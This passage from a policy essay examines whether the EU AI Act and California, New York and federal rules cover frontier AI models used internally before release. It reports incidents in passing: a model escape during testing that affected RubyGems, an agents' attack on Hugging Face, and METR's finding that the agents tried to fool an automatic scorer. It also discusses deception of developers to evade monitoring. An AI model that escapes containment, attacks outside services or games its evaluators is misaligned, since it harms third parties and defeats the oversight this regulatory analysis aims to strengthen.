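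The Commission's handling of incident reports suggests that it already considers some testing covered. Soares writes that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required under the Act about an escape during testing in May. That incident affected RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this attack was also reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

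### What could the AI Office do about an unreleased model?

The AI Office probably has the formal power to restrict models from the European market, though accounts conflict. Soares reports that since August it has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says it can ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models. But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that it cannot restrict models from the market and that fines are its strongest enforcement tool.

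His practical concern is still reasonable, because a company can't withdraw a prototype it never put on the market. It can also shut down the model that caused the trouble and switch to another, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares. Pandit would prefer regulators to make clear what precautions they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed a safety problem. These precautions would apply to how the company works, so they would remain useful after it replaced the model.

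An order like this requires reliable information from inside the company. The Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, according to an open letter that Uuk summarises. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

### American laws that name internal use

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. California regulators therefore don't have to decide whether an employee's use of a model resembles a sale. The law still applies only above its compute threshold.

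The requirement to report accidents is much narrower. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "critical safety incident" with four categories. Arnold and Llerena explain that three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

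In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face attack met all the conditions of the fourth category. METR's later finding that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer makes it easier to argue that the attack involved deception. But a prosecutor would still have to show that the attack revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the known damage was modest. The reports need to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

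Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to tell whether an incident involved deception or showed a serious risk. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even when nobody was hurt. They also criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of internal use. A state agency may be unable to act on a warning that the federal government would take seriously.

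The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of a large developer while they did academic research. New York has since moved closer to California's framework. An exemption for universities is easy to check, but it depends on who does the work and not on how dangerous the work is. This matters little as long as few universities can afford to train a frontier model.

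At the federal level, President Trump and six companies agreed to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors can examine a company's unreleased models as well as its products. But because the accord is voluntary, outsiders have little recourse if a company withholds the models that matter most.

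A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The pause would restrict research directly, whether or not a company planned to sell the result. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would apply mainly to work inside laboratories, which is hard to regulate with the EU's market-entry test.

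### Would stricter rules slow science?

The main argument for a broad research exclusion is that paperwork slows experiments and burdens small laboratories most. Wernick and Meding describe what a university researcher might face if the Act applied. If her system were high-risk, she would have to document her design choices and data and manage the system's risks throughout its life, even after publishing her paper. She probably has neither the time nor the legal training to do this. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million, depending on the breach.

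Some critics think the existing exclusions are already too narrow for academics. Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act covers a model that a research group uses itself or gives directly to a collaborator, but it may not cover posting the model online with a paper, which leading AI conferences encourage. A partnership with a company can also put the exclusion at risk, because the model may no longer serve only scientific purposes.

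US export control releases researchers from restrictions when they publish, whereas under the AI Act, publishing a model may trigger legal duties. A university group that shares its model so that others can check the work might have to comply, while a company that keeps a far stronger model secret might not.

Wernick and Meding may overstate how often this would happen. The Act covers supply in the course of a commercial activity, and a professor who posts a model for other scientists could argue that her activity is not commercial. But Pistillo notes that under EU product guidance even a non-profit organisation may count as commercial, depending on the circumstances. Some researchers may decide not to publish simply because they are unsure whether the Act covers them.

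Their argument is a good reason to protect academic publication, but it does not justify exempting a frontier developer's internal work. The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply only to the most advanced ones, which few organisations can build. The EU could clarify that posting a modest research model is not a commercial activity, and could separately clarify that using a frontier model inside a company triggers the Act.

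Frontier developers can object that stricter rules would slow their safety research as well. A company may need to test a model without safeguards to learn which precautions are necessary, and requiring complete documentation first would delay the discovery of danger. Badly designed reporting duties can also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough risk assessments if it has to report only what they find and no law sets a minimum for them. They suggest periodic reports, with a short initial notice when an incident needs urgent attention.

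These arguments concern what the duties should be and when they should fall due, but they don't show that a model should be free of duties until its developer sells it. Arnold and Llerena point out that the models developers use internally will usually be stronger than the ones they offer the public. If that gap grows, a market-entry test will leave the most capable models unsupervised for longer.

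The market-entry test is therefore a poor way to decide when oversight of a frontier model should begin. Its advantage is that a sale or public release has a clear date, which outsiders can usually check. A law could get much of the same clarity by using the date when employees first use a model for ordinary work, if companies had to record it. Oversight that began then would still come too late for an accident during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

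A purpose test works better as a small exception than as a general boundary. The strict wording of Article 2(6) can exempt a model organism without exempting a commercial model that happens to help with science. An AI company's research and commercial work both involve improving AI, so if lawmakers removed the word "sole", the company could describe almost any internal use as research.
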